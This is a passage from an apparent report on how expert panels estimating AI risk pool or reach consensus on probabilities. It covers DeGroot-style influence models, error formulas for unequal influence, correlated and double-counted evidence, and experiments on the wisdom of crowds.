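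An expert's influence also depends on how influential their listeners are. In the original hub example, suppose that E gives B all of the 0.2 that E had divided among A, B, C and D. B's influence rises from 1/14 to 2/7, even though only E listens to B, because everyone listens to E. The influence of A, C and D falls to zero.

In this model, a member's stubbornness is the weight they put on their own estimate. Suppose a panel has no chair, and four of its five members put 0.5 on themselves and divide the rest equally among their colleagues. The fifth, E, keeps 0.9 and also divides the rest equally. The others give E no more weight than they give each other, yet E gets 5/9 of the influence (56%) because E's estimate, which starts at 60%, changes more slowly than theirs. The consensus is 37.4%. If E refused to move at all, E would eventually have all the influence. Two such members with different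 opinions would prevent a consensus, and a later section covers that case.

Influence in a group gives some indication of competence, but status also affects how much weight people give to what they hear. Martini and Sprenger point out that some members get more respect because of their position or appearance, and that professional reputation, age and gender can distort judgments of expertise. Studies they cite found only a modest correlation between perceived and actual expertise. In other experiments they survey, however, better-informed members tended to carry more weight even when the group didn't explicitly rank its members.

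### Hearing someone and being moved by them

A list of who talked to whom would not reveal most of these differences. Communication makes influence possible, but two people can hear the same speaker and react very differently. Moussaïd, Noriega Campero and Almaatouq (2018), in *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions*, separate the two in a computer simulation. Three people take turns to speak, and everyone hears every speaker. After each turn, the listeners move part of the way toward the speaker's current estimate:

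new estimate = old estimate + *w* × (speaker's estimate − old estimate)

The fraction *w* can differ for each pair. In one example, three people start at 0.6, 0.3 and −0.8. When everyone uses *w* = 0.3, the group settles near 0.2. When the person who started at 0.6 has more influence than the others, it settles near 0.6. Both runs have the same opening estimates and order of speakers, so a transcript of who spoke when would not distinguish them unless it also showed how far each listener moved.

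In this model, unlike DeGroot's, people respond to one speaker at a time, so the speaking order matters. If A to E each speak once, with *w* = 0.3 for everyone, the panel's mean ends at 27.6% when E speaks first and the others follow from the highest estimate to the lowest. In the reverse order, it ends at 12.8%. Early speakers shift their colleagues' estimates, and those colleagues pass on part of that shift when they speak. Moussaïd and colleagues also found that early speakers had more effect on the result of a discussion.

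Speaking late had a different advantage in their simulations. When the same group held 100 discussions, members adjusted their trust in each colleague according to the first estimate that colleague had announced. Late speakers had already taken the others' estimates into account, so the figures they announced were usually better than their original ones. Over time, they gained trust they hadn't earned. Similarly, if E spoke last in the example, E would announce 19.6%, and the others would never learn that E had started at 60%.

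The updating rule implies that talking more often should also have a strong effect, though these simulations don't test this because everyone had the same chance of speaking at each turn. If all listeners use the same *w* and chance decides who speaks next, each person's influence on the consensus equals, on average, their share of the turns. If E takes half the turns and the others take an eighth each, the expected consensus is 34.6%, even though nobody considers E more credible than anyone else. Real listeners, however, may tire of someone who talks too much.

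These are simulations rather than observations of human groups, and their exact figures depend on the assumed rule. They do show why including every expert and letting them speak doesn't ensure equal influence.

### Should rational people accept the consensus?

DeGroot meant his model as a guide to how people should reach agreement, but he concentrated on the mathematics. The philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner offered a justification in a 1981 book, arguing that rational people who respect one another are committed to the consensus that repeated averaging produces.

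According to this argument, if A thinks E has some competence on cyberattacks, E's estimate of 60% gives A a reason to doubt A's own estimate of 2%. Refusing to move is equivalent to giving everyone else a weight of zero, which would be dogmatic if A respects them. After one round of averaging, A is at 31% and E at 49.9%. They still disagree and still respect each other, so by the same reasoning they should average again, and keep averaging until they agree. They then agree on the probability and also, in effect, on how much each original opinion should count.

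Repeatedly revising opinions in this way has some formal support. Martini and Sprenger cite work that represents each revision as Bayesian updating, with each person learning from the others' announced opinions. The procedure can therefore, at least in principle, meet an independent standard of rationality. In *Consensual decision-making among epistemic peers*, Hartmann, Martini and Sprenger (2009) define when people treat one another as equally good judges and prove that the model supports equal weights in that case.

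The argument shows that A should take E's opinion into account, but it's much less clear that A should do so with an arithmetic average, as Lehrer and Wagner propose. Respect alone is no reason to prefer that to a geometric average. If the evaluators averaged their log odds with the same trust weights, the consensus would be 38.8% instead of 45.5% with E as the hub, and 6.9% instead of 10.1% with B as the hub. Martini and Sprenger add that the arithmetic average is sensitive to outliers, which is a problem if people assign their trust before they know who holds an extreme opinion.

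Repeating the process is harder to defend. In the first round, A learns E's estimate. In the second, A also learns a little of what B, C and D think, because E's revised estimate reflects their opinions. By then, every opinion has reached every evaluator. Later rounds only mix the same five opinions again, yet A's estimate still rises from 40.4% to 45.5%. A agreed to give E half the weight, but in the final figure E's opinion has 71% of the weight and A's own has 7%. A has learned nothing about the attack or about E's competence that justifies the difference.

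Lehrer and Wagner also offered an interpretation that avoids this double counting. One table of weights covers how well each member knows the subject, a second how well each member can recognize people who know it, a third how well each can recognize good judges of expertise, and so on. Multiplying the tables combines these assessments. The second level makes sense because someone who knows little about cyberattacks may still know whom to ask. But hardly anyone has opinions about a colleague's fifth- or sixth-order expertise, and Martini and Sprenger argue that such opinions shouldn't matter as much as those about the subject itself.

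The argument also doesn't cover how people should choose their trust weights. If A trusts E because E has a famous employer, that mistake will affect everyone's final answer. A can also give E no weight on this question without being dogmatic, if A has a good reason, such as having found an error in E's calculation.

Martini, Sprenger and a colleague therefore concluded in an earlier paper that the model suits decisions without a factual answer better than estimates of fact. Friends choosing a restaurant may reasonably let the person with the strongest preference decide, and they learn how strong each preference is through further rounds of compromise. On an AI risk panel, the nearest equivalent is deciding how much risk to accept. The same reasoning doesn't apply to estimating the probability of an attack, because E's unwillingness to compromise doesn't make an attack more likely.

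### Trust that falls with distance

DeGroot's evaluators keep the same trust weights however far apart their opinions are. They also have to know each other's opinions or identities to assign weights at all, which Carvalho and Larson consider a drawback on sensitive subjects. They propose to calculate the weights from the opinions themselves. For a yes-or-no question, the weight that evaluator *i* puts on evaluator *j* is

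*wᵢⱼ* = *αᵢ*/(*ε* + |*pᵢ* − *pⱼ*|)

Here *ε* is a small positive number that prevents division by zero, and *αᵢ* scales each evaluator's weights so that they add up to 1. Each evaluator gives more weight to opinions closer to their own. A computer recalculates the weights after every round. Because no weight ever falls to zero, the panel always reaches a consensus, and the weights all approach 1/*n*.

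Experts can have unequal influence on the result even though their weights become equal in the limit, because most of the movement happens earlier. In Carvalho and Larson's example, three experts start at 90%, 5% and 20%, and *ε* is 0.01. In the first round, the expert at 90% puts 97.5% of the weight on their own opinion and moves only to 88.1%. The two lower estimates are close together, so they reinforce each other. The final consensus is 31.75%, below the ordinary average of 38.3%.

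For evaluators A to E, the same rule with *ε* = 0.01 gives about 14%, well below the linear pool's 19.4%. A initially puts 17.5% of the weight on B and only 1.2% on E. The range of estimates falls below one percentage point after about fifteen rounds, which are steps in a calculation and need no meetings. Despite its name, the "consensual" pool is a form of independent pooling, because the evaluators never have to change their minds.

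Carvalho and Larson justify the weights with the quadratic score, which ranks forecasts the same way as the Brier score. If A believes the probability is 2%, A must expect B's 5% to score better than E's 60%, so a rational A who wants a good score would rather report B's answer than E's. This reasoning is correct, but it means A judges the other evaluators by the opinion that is in dispute. If only E has read a crucial incident report, E's answer will be far from the others for a good reason, and the rule will discount it for being far away.

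Carvalho and Larson tested the method on 267 American football games from the 2005–06 season, using forecasts from a contest with 519 registered participants. On average, 432 of them gave a probability for each game. The comparison included equal weights and an older rule that bases each forecaster's weight on the distance to the opinion furthest from their own. The error in the table is the average probability that a method gave to the losing team. The Brier scores follow from the means and standard deviations they report.

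| Method | Winners picked | Average error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensual pool | 185 of 267 | 0.4115 | 0.202 |
| Equal-weight average | 180 of 267 | 0.4176 | 0.203 |
| Older distance rule | 183 of 267 | 0.4295 | 0.205 |

The consensual pool did best, and its advantage in average error was statistically significant. But forecasters can lower their expected error on this measure by exaggerating. A forecaster who believes that a team has a 60% chance of winning expects an error of 0.48 if she says so, and 0.40 if she claims to be certain that it will win. The Brier score doesn't reward exaggeration, and on that score the consensual pool beat the simple average by about 0.0005. It also picked five more winners, a small difference over one season. As with the Metaculus questions, the results are weak evidence about rare harms, and there were many forecasters with plenty of public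 information. The test gives little reason to expect that discounting opinions far from the rest would help a panel of five, where the person with the unusual estimate may be the only one with the relevant evidence.

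## How unequal influence changes the error

The consensus of evaluators A to E depends heavily on who the hub is, and no single outcome can show which hub gives the best estimate. However, a panel's average error can be calculated from the influence weights and the accuracy of its members. Equal weights give a lower average error more often than one might expect, but not always.

### The random error of a weighted average

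Each evaluator's answer is *xᵢ* = *t* + *b* + *eᵢ*, the sum of the true value, a bias and a random error. Because the influence weights add up to 1, the consensus is

*t* + *b* + *π₁e₁* + *π₂e₂* + … + *πₙeₙ*

To find the expected squared error, subtract *t*, square the rest and average over many questions. If the random errors are independent, products such as *e₁e₂* are positive and negative in equal measure and average zero, so only the squares remain:

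expected squared error = *b*² + *π₁*²*σ₁*² + *π₂*²*σ₂*² + … + *πₙ*²*σₙ*²

Here *σᵢ*² is evaluator *i*'s error variance, the average of *eᵢ*². The formula also applies to a linear pool if the analyst's weights replace the influence weights. Changing the weights does not change a bias that all evaluators share.

If all the evaluators have the same error variance *σ*², the random part of the panel's error is *σ*² times the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 5 × 0.2² = 0.20 for five equal weights and (5/7)² + 4 × (1/14)² = 0.53 for the hub network. Deferring to a hub who is no more accurate than the others therefore makes the random part 2.65 times as large as it would be with simple averaging.

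One divided by the sum of squared weights is the effective number of evaluators: how many equally weighted independent evaluators would give the same random error. The influence patterns from the previous section compare as follows:

| Panel of five | Largest influence weight | Sum of squared weights | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal influence | 20% | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| Chair hears everyone, others hear only the chair | 38% | 0.24 | 4.1 |
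| One stubborn member | 56% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| Hub | 71% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Hub who listens only to B | 71% | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| One person decides | 100% | 1.00 | 1.0 |

So five people can meet, talk and agree, and the result can have the random error of an average of two.

Mild inequality costs little. *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (2020) uses a single number *ω* for centralization and writes the collective estimate as *ω* times the hub's opinion plus (1 − *ω*) times the ordinary average. The sum of squared weights is then

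1/*n* + *ω*²(1 − 1/*n*)

Because *ω* is squared, small values add little error. For a panel of five, *ω* = 0.1 raises the random error from 0.20 to 0.208 and *ω* = 0.3 raises it to 0.27, but *ω* = 0.5 doubles it to 0.40. The hub network has *ω* = 0.64.

These formulas apply to whatever scale the evaluators average on. For rare harms, errors are more plausibly similar in size in log odds than in percentage points, since an estimate of a 5% risk can't be 20 points too low. The log odds of A to E have a standard deviation of 1.63. If that disagreement consists entirely of independent, unbiased errors, one evaluator's odds are typically wrong by a factor of about five. Averaging the log odds equally reduces the typical error to a factor of 2.1, but the hub network reduces it only to 3.3. These results all assume that errors centre on the truth. The errors in skewed estimates often don't, and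 a centralized network can then give the more accurate estimate, as the experiments in the next section show.

### When the hub knows more

A panel may defer to someone because that person really is better informed. Suppose the hub's error variance is *h* times that of each colleague. In units of a colleague's error variance, the hub network has a random error of (25*h* + 1)/49 and the equal-weight average has (*h* + 4)/25. The hub network wins when

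(25*h* + 1)/49 < (*h* + 4)/25, that is, when *h* < 0.30

The hub's typical error must therefore be less than about 54% of a colleague's, since 0.54 is roughly the square root of 0.30. Being somewhat better is not enough:

| Hub's error variance (others = 1) | Equal weights | Hub network | Best possible weights | Best weight for the hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 20% |
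| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 71% |

The equal-weight column falls by a third from top to bottom, and the hub column falls by more than nine tenths. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) makes the same general point, that the effect of discussion in highly centralized networks depends on how accurate the central members are.

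The threshold falls as the hub's influence grows. The chair, with 38% of the influence, improves on equal weights only if *h* is below 0.61. The stubborn member, with 56%, does so only if *h* is below 0.41, and a member who decides alone does so only if *h* is below 0.17.

The error also depends on how reliably a panel can identify its best member. Suppose one of the five has only a tenth of the others' error variance. If that person becomes the hub, the random error is 0.07. If anyone else does, it is 0.53. Equal weights give 0.16, so the panel has to pick the right hub about 80% of the time before deferring reduces the error on average. That is a high success rate to expect, given the modest correlation between perceived and actual expertise that Martini and Sprenger report.

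A hub's personal bias increases the error further. It has a weight of 5/7 in the hub network's consensus and 1/5 in an equal average, so it contributes almost 13 times as much to the squared error in the hub network.

### The best weights

If the errors are independent and unbiased, the best weights are proportional to one over each evaluator's error variance:

*πᵢ* = (1/*σᵢ*²) / (1/*σ₁*² + 1/*σ₂*² + … + 1/*σₙ*²)

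An evaluator with half the error variance of a colleague should get twice the weight. *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (Tian, Wang and Bullo, 2022) proves this for any process in which opinions end up as weighted averages of the initial ones. It also proves that if all the error variances are equal, no pattern of influence can improve on equal weights.

If less accurate members always have more influence, the result is always worse than equal weighting. Giving more accurate members more influence doesn't always improve the result, because a panel can give its best member too much. Tian and colleagues give a condition that guarantees improvement over equal weighting. In every pair, the more accurate member must have at least as much influence as the other, but by no larger a factor than the ratio of their error variances. In the hub network, the hub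 has ten times each colleague's influence, so the guarantee applies only when *h* is 0.1 or less. Between 0.1 and 0.30, the network still beats equal weighting, but it would do better if the panel trusted the hub a little less.

Stubbornness can improve the consensus if the more stubborn members are also more accurate. When members divide their attention equally among their colleagues, each member's influence is inversely proportional to the weight they put on other people's opinions. The stubborn member from the previous section gives others a weight of 0.1, while everyone else gives 0.5, and so has five times a colleague's influence. That is the ideal amount if the member's error variance is a fifth of a colleague's. A panel whose stubbornness matched its accuracy this closely would reach the best possible consensus without anyone calculating a weight, but discussion would do harm if the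 worst-informed members were the most stubborn.

Correlated errors complicate the weights. Let *C* be the table of the evaluators' error variances and covariances (a covariance is the average product of two evaluators' errors). With **1** for a column of ones, the best weights are

*π* = *C*⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀ*C*⁻¹**1**)

Razaq and Altafini (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions*, work through several cases. If two of three equally accurate evaluators always give identical answers, the best weights are 0.25 for each of them and 0.5 for the third, so the pair counts as one person. In another case, one evaluator has an error variance of 1, a second has 2, and their covariance is 1, as would happen if the second took the first's answer and added some noise. The best weight for the second is then zero, and weighting the two equally gives an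 error variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the first evaluator alone.

The best weights are sometimes negative. Razaq and Altafini consider two evaluators with error variances of 2 and 60 and a covariance of 10. When the first errs by 1, the second errs in the same direction by 5 on average. If the second's answer is far above the first's, the first is probably also too high, and an analyst should adjust it downward. The best weights, 1.19 and −0.19, reduce the error variance to 0.48, compared with 2 for the first evaluator alone and 20.5 for the equal average. A panel whose members only move toward one another cannot reproduce these weights, because a negative weight requires someone to move away from a colleague's opinion.

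An analyst should still be wary of such weights. If the covariance in that example were really zero, they would give an error variance of 5.0, two and a half times that of the first evaluator alone. Estimating a covariance takes many resolved questions that both people answered. Where there is no track record, equal weights have the advantage that a bad estimate of someone's skill can't make them badly wrong. A later section covers how well weights based on measured accuracy have worked.

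### Errors that evaluators share

AI risk panels draw on a small body of evidence, so their members' errors are unlikely to be independent. In the simplest model, every evaluator has error variance *σ*² and every pair of errors has the same correlation *r*, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The products that averaged to zero before now average *rσ*². Adding them up gives

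random error = *σ*² × [*r* + (1 − *r*) × (sum of squared weights)]

The first term contains no weights. However the analyst or the panel distributes influence, that part of the error remains:

| Correlation *r* | Five, equal weights | Five, hub network | One hundred, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

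When evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a hundred evaluators do about as well as two independent ones. Adding another thousand would barely help, but adding a few people who work from different evidence might help a great deal. Razaq and Altafini note that a large enough group beats its best member when errors are independent, but may never do so at any size when errors are positively correlated. At *r* = 0.5, one outsider with less than half the usual error variance would beat an equal-weight panel of any number of ordinary members.

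Correlation also narrows the gap between the two methods, because it leaves less independent error for averaging to cancel. The hub network's random error is 2.65 times that of equal weighting when *r* = 0, 1.28 times when *r* = 0.5, and 1.08 times when *r* = 0.8. A hub also needs less of an advantage to be worth following, since the threshold for *h* rises from 0.30 to 0.67 when *r* = 0.5.

Who is on the panel may matter more than whether it uses pooling or consensus when all its members have read the same few incident reports.

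### Large panels

Even a large panel can be inaccurate, depending on how its members influence each other. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) applies DeGroot's model to ever larger networks and shows that the consensus converges to the truth if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks to zero.

The error formula shows why. Call the greatest influence weight *m*. The sum of squared weights is at least *m*², because that is one of its terms. It is at most *m*, because replacing one factor of each square by *m* can only raise the total, and the weights themselves add up to 1. If everyone has the same error variance, then

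*m*² × *σ*² ≤ random error ≤ *m* × *σ*²

If *m* goes to zero, so does the random error, but if *m* stays above some fixed positive level, the random error stays above a positive level too. The bounds are also useful for panels of ordinary size. For example, if no evaluator has more than 5% of the influence, the effective number of evaluators is at least 20.

In the hub network, *m* doesn't shrink as members are added. If each new member gives the hub half their weight, and the hub spreads the same 0.2 over all the members, the hub keeps 5/7 of the influence. Increasing the membership from 5 to 1,000 therefore lowers the random error only from 0.53 to 0.51. The panel does better, but not much better, with a chair whom everyone hears and who gives all opinions equal weight. The chair's influence is *n*/(3*n* − 2), which approaches a third as the panel grows, so the panel never counts as more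 than nine evaluators.

Golub and Jackson show that a small group, as well as a single person, can have this effect if everyone else gives it some minimum share of attention, directly or through others. Suppose a very large panel includes a three-person team that wrote a well-known report. Each panelist outside the team gives it a total weight of only 0.1, while each team member puts 0.9 on the team and 0.1 on everyone else. The team's influence *s* satisfies *s* = 0.9*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*), so *s* is one half. If the three members share that influence equally, the whole panel counts as at most twelve evaluators, even though nobody outside the team seems to defer to it much.

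An AI risk panel may violate any of the theorem's assumptions. The most important is that initial opinions are unbiased, meaning that each equals the truth on average. If the true risk is 10% but evaluators answer 4% on average, a large and perfectly balanced network will converge to 4%. The theorem also assumes that the initial errors are independent. If they aren't, the shared part of the error remains however large the network is. Golub and Jackson also assume that the errors have a minimum variance, which rules out networks that reach the truth only because some members are almost infallible. Finally, the theorem assumes that everyone starts with an opinion, keeps the same trust weights and continues updating until opinions settle.

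DeGroot's model assumes that everyone starts with an opinion, but on a broad panel many members may have no view about, say, industrial control systems until a colleague supplies one. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends the model to such cases and finds that networks which would otherwise have combined all the evidence may then reflect only part of it. An informed member's weight depends on how many uninformed people adopt that member's view and on how connected those people are. Suppose only two of ten equally connected panellists start with a view, and seven of the other eight adopt the first one's view while one adopts the second's. The first then has 80% of the influence and the second 20%, so the panel of ten counts as about one and a half evaluators.

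Accuracy in the limit is also a weaker property than making the best use of the evidence. Golub and Jackson contrast their theorem with an earlier result for groups of fixed size, in which the consensus is optimal only if the trust weights satisfy a very exact condition. Large networks can still reach an accurate consensus when the weights are somewhat wrong, but panels of five or ten can't rely on this.

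### Counting the same evidence twice

That earlier result comes from *Persuasion Bias, Social Influence, and Unidimensional Opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003). Persuasion bias is their term for treating repeated information as further support, as DeGroot's evaluators do in later rounds. With this bias, someone's influence depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are. Golub and Jackson cite experiments in which people in three-person networks updated fairly well in some circumstances, but less well with repeated observations and with indirect information of uncertain origin.

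The same error can occur when nobody on the panel is naive and an analyst collects the answers separately. Suppose that A, B and C each have independent evidence of equal quality. Before the analyst contacts them, B has a conversation with A and sensibly averages A's view with B's own. C does the same. With *a*, *b* and *c* for what each person's own evidence suggests, the three answers are *a*, (*a* + *b*)/2 and (*a* + *c*)/2. The equal-weight pool is

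[*a* + (*a* + *b*)/2 + (*a* + *c*)/2] / 3 = (2/3)*a* + (1/6)*b* + (1/6)*c*

A's evidence gets a weight of 2/3, and the other two evaluators' evidence gets 1/6 each. The sum of squared weights is 1/2, so the three evaluators are equivalent to two equally weighted ones. If A's evidence points to 40% and the others' to 10%, the analyst receives estimates of 40%, 25% and 25% and reports their average, 30%. Pooling the three pieces of evidence equally would have given 20%.

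Talking to A halved the error variance of B's and C's individual answers, from 1 to 0.5. But it raised the error variance of the average of all three answers from 0.33 to 0.5, so that average is now no better than B's revised answer alone. People can therefore be right to feel that a conversation improved their judgment even when it made the panel less accurate.

An analyst who knew about the conversations could undo the damage. Leaving out A's answer and averaging the other two would give A's evidence a weight of 1/2 and theirs 1/4 each, which raises the effective number from 2 to 2.7. The full correction gives A's answer a weight of −1/3 and the others 2/3 each:

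−(1/3) × 40% + (2/3) × 25% + (2/3) × 25% = 20%

This restores equal weight to all three pieces of evidence. A made no mistake, but gets a negative weight because the other two answers already include A's view.

The evaluators' answers in this example were dependent even though the analyst contacted them separately and none of them saw the others' answers, as independent pooling seems to require. The influence came earlier. Specialists in AI risk attend the same workshops and read one another's forecasts, and questioning them separately doesn't remove that influence. The analyst can, however, ask each evaluator which reports, tests and colleagues they relied on. If four of five name the same report, she knows that the sum of squared weights will understate the error, even if she can't say by how much.

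### Why a narrower spread proves little

When independent estimates lie close together, their average is probably precise. Statisticians estimate its error variance by dividing the variance among the answers by the number of answers. After a discussion, this calculation can fail badly. The table applies it to the hub network, again with independent, unbiased errors and an error variance of 1 for each initial opinion:

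| Round | Expected variance among the five estimates | Error variance it suggests for their mean | Actual error variance of their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |

The calculation is correct before the discussion. Over two rounds, the panel's estimates move closer together while their mean gets less accurate. The calculation then understates the error variance by a factor of almost 50, so the typical error looks about one seventh of its real size.

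A narrower spread doesn't show that the discussion did harm, either. If all five evaluators trusted everyone equally, they would agree completely after one round, and the error variance would stay at 0.20. An observer would therefore see complete agreement both in a panel that counts as five evaluators and in one that counts as two. Golub and Jackson also point out that how quickly people reach a consensus is unrelated to whether it is correct.

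Members can be misled by the improvement in their own estimates. In the hub network, A's error variance falls from 1 to 0.53, and everyone else's estimate improves too, including the hub's. The average of the initial answers was more accurate than the final estimates, but the panel can't make that comparison unless someone wrote those answers down before the discussion.

Razaq and Altafini describe an extreme version, in which some members move away from the opinions of people they distrust. The group can then settle into two camps with opposite values. In one example, the true value is 5. The group's average starts with an expected value of 5 and a variance of 1.44, and ends with an expected value of 0.65 and a variance of 0.10. Much of the fall in variance occurs because the two camps' values cancel in the average. Opposite values make little sense for probabilities, so the example doesn't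 model a risk panel, but it shows how far an average can move from the true value while its variance falls.

Agreement can also leave evidence unused. Suppose a target runs one of two versions of a program, and an AI system can break into only one of them. B knows which version the target runs, and C knows which version the system can break into. If every combination is equally likely, each of them puts the chance of a successful attack at 50%. Because their figures match, comparing them gives neither a reason to revise, even though what they know together determines whether the attack would work.

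Kearns, Roth and Ryu (2025), in *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning*, study the same problem in networks of prediction models that share predictions but not data. They prove that a hub can keep a substantial error even if the spokes together have all the information needed for a perfect prediction, and that adding more spokes doesn't guarantee an improvement. Long chains do better, provided that each kind of evidence recurs often along the chain, because later models can then use their own data to extract more from the predictions they receive. B and C can avoid the need for a long chain by telling each other what they know as well as what they estimate.

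## What experiments on group estimates found

The formulas in the last two sections treat influence weights as fixed, but people change how much they listen to others. Most of the formulas also assume that estimates centre on the truth, though people's guesses are often too high or too low on average. Researchers have tested group estimation on several thousand volunteers, usually by asking everyone for a private answer, letting the group communicate and then asking again. Some groups became more accurate and others less, and much of the later research has been about why.

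### Seeing other people's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 people factual questions and had them answer each one five times. Between rounds, participants saw the average of the other participants' answers, all of those answers, or, in a control condition, nothing.

Seeing other people's answers made the estimates less diverse but didn't reduce the group's collective error. The true value also ended up closer to the edge of the range of answers, so the range became a worse guide for an outside observer. In the hub example, a true value of 20% lies well inside the initial range of estimates but outside the range after one round of deferring to E. Participants also grew more confident as their answers converged, although they were no more accurate.

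This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The damage was mostly to diversity and to the signals people use to judge reliability, and a group average can stay accurate despite both. A later team combined these data with two other experiments in which people exchanged only numbers, and found that the average had moved closer to the truth in 61% of trials (a trial is one group answering one question).

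*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) offers an early explanation for such mixed results. It models people as particles that drift at random and attract one another, and the model reproduces the results of an earlier experiment. It concludes that social influence can't be called helpful or harmful in general, because its effect depends on how diverse and how accurate the group was at the start.

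### Equal networks, stars and isolated people

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, varied whose answers people could see. They recruited people online for an "Intelligence Game" and assigned them at random to groups of 40. Thirteen groups formed equal networks, in which everyone saw the average answer of four neighbours. Another thirteen formed stars, in which 39 people saw only the answer of one central person, who saw the average of theirs. People in eight control groups had the same chances to revise their answers but saw nobody else's.

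Most questions came with a picture. Participants estimated the number of candies in a jar, the calories in a meal or the percentage of people in a crowd who were wearing hats. They had one minute for each of three answers and earned more for accurate ones. The table gives the error of the group mean, in standard deviations of the initial answers to each question:

| Groups | First answer | Third answer |
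|---|---|---|
| Equal networks | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Isolated controls | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Stars, hub on the truth's side of the mean | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Stars, hub on the other side | 0.84 | 1.01 |

The average error fell in 12 of the 13 equal networks, so communication can improve a group's estimate even when nobody brings new evidence. But the error of the mean fell by only 11%, while the spread of answers fell by 43%, from 0.96 to 0.55, so growing agreement was again a poor guide to accuracy.

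Individual members improved more than the groups did. Their average error fell from 0.99 to 0.76, mostly because they moved toward the group mean, which was already more accurate than a typical answer. Before any communication, only about 35% of people were closer to the truth than their group's mean.

In the star networks, the result depended on whether the hub was on the same side of the mean as the truth. It was in 30 of the 57 usable estimates, just over half. Weighting the two changes in the table by these counts suggests that stars reduced the error by about 0.05 on average, compared with 0.08 for equal networks. (This is approximate, because the published averages count groups, not questions.) So the two kinds of network may differ less in their average result than in how much that result varies, which matters to a regulator who commissions only one panel.

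Choosing the hub by past accuracy would hardly have helped here, because people who did well on one kind of question were barely more likely to do well on another. Becker and colleagues found average correlations of only 0.04 for the counting questions and 0.03 for the percentages.

### Why the equal networks improved

In DeGroot's model, the group mean stays unchanged if everyone in an equal network gives their neighbours the same weight. The mean did change, so some people must have had more influence than others, even though everyone had the same number of connections.

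Becker and colleagues' explanation is that accurate people revised less, which gave them more influence, as it did for the stubborn member of the five-person panel. The correlation between a person's initial error and the size of their revision was 0.25 (0.13 for the first revision and 0.37 for the second), after adjusting for how far that person started from their neighbours' average. The adjustment matters because a person with a wild guess usually has further to move.

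This makes influence only slightly unequal, which fits the modest gain. Suppose the members of a panel of five each divide their attention equally among their colleagues. If four members put half their weight on their colleagues' estimates and the most accurate member puts 40%, that member ends up with 24% of the influence instead of 20%.

The thirteen equal networks support this explanation only loosely. The error fell by 0.01 in the group with the weakest link between error and revision (0.06). It fell by 0.13 and 0.16 in the two groups with the strongest links (0.47 and 0.46), but rose slightly in a group with a link of 0.31.

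Individual behaviour was also noisy. About one in six first revisions moved away from the neighbours' average or went past it, which DeGroot's model doesn't allow. In October 2017, the journal that had published the study printed a critical letter by Bruggeman and a response. In *Reply to Bruggeman*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) maintained that learning in decentralized networks is robust to noise. They also repeated that their result holds only if more accurate people put more weight on their own estimates.

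Groups of 40 should be fairly robust to independent mistakes, which mostly cancel when everyone has about the same influence. In a panel of five, such mistakes add eight times as much to the error variance. In a star network, where everyone is connected only through one central member, that member's mistakes reach everyone.

The condition tolerates noise, but it can fail when a question has a tempting wrong answer. The people who are wrong can then be the most certain, and their stubbornness pulls the group away from the right answer. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* studies people who repeatedly share and update their opinions about facts, and advises caution in using such methods for important decisions.

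Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, modelled how people revise their estimates after seeing other people's, and used the model to identify subgroups that resist influence. Their method uses those subgroups' answers to improve the collective estimate. It requires each person's answers from before and after communication, which most real panels could easily record. They also found that people combine their own estimate with other people's by taking a weighted geometric mean, whereas DeGroot's model uses an arithmetic one.

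### When a few guesses are very high

Guesses at positive quantities often have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most people guess low and a few guess enormously high. Those few high guesses can dominate the mean.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, argue that concentrated influence can help when only a few people hold extreme opinions. A hub, or highly influential member, chosen at random probably isn't one of them, so giving that person extra weight usually pulls the group away from the extreme guesses. They simulated panels of 50 whose estimates followed a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the estimates follow a bell curve. Concentrated influence came closer to the truth more often when people tended to overestimate or when their estimates varied widely. Equal influence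 did better when people tended to underestimate and their estimates were close together.

They then reanalysed four earlier experiments, including those of Lorenz and of Becker and their colleagues. The data cover 2,885 participants in 99 groups, who produced 687 group estimates on 54 tasks. For each task, the researchers calculated a number *R* between 0 and 1 that indicates whether a normal or a log-normal curve fits the initial answers better. Both fit equally well at 0.5, and the log-normal curve fits better above 0.5, as it did for most tasks. Groups were more likely to improve after communicating when *R* was higher. In the researchers' statistical model, equal influence gave the smaller error when *R* was below 0.5, and concentrated influence did when it was above 0.5.

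The running example shows why being closer more often is different from having a smaller average error. Suppose that the true risk is 10%. The linear pool of 19.4% is then 9.4 points too high, and the five possible hubs give these results:

| Hub | Consensus | Error (points) | Closer than the linear pool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.2% | 1.8 | Yes |
| B | 10.1% | 0.1 | Yes |
| C | 13.4% | 3.4 | Yes |
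| D | 19.8% | 9.8 | No |
| E | 45.5% | 35.5 | No |

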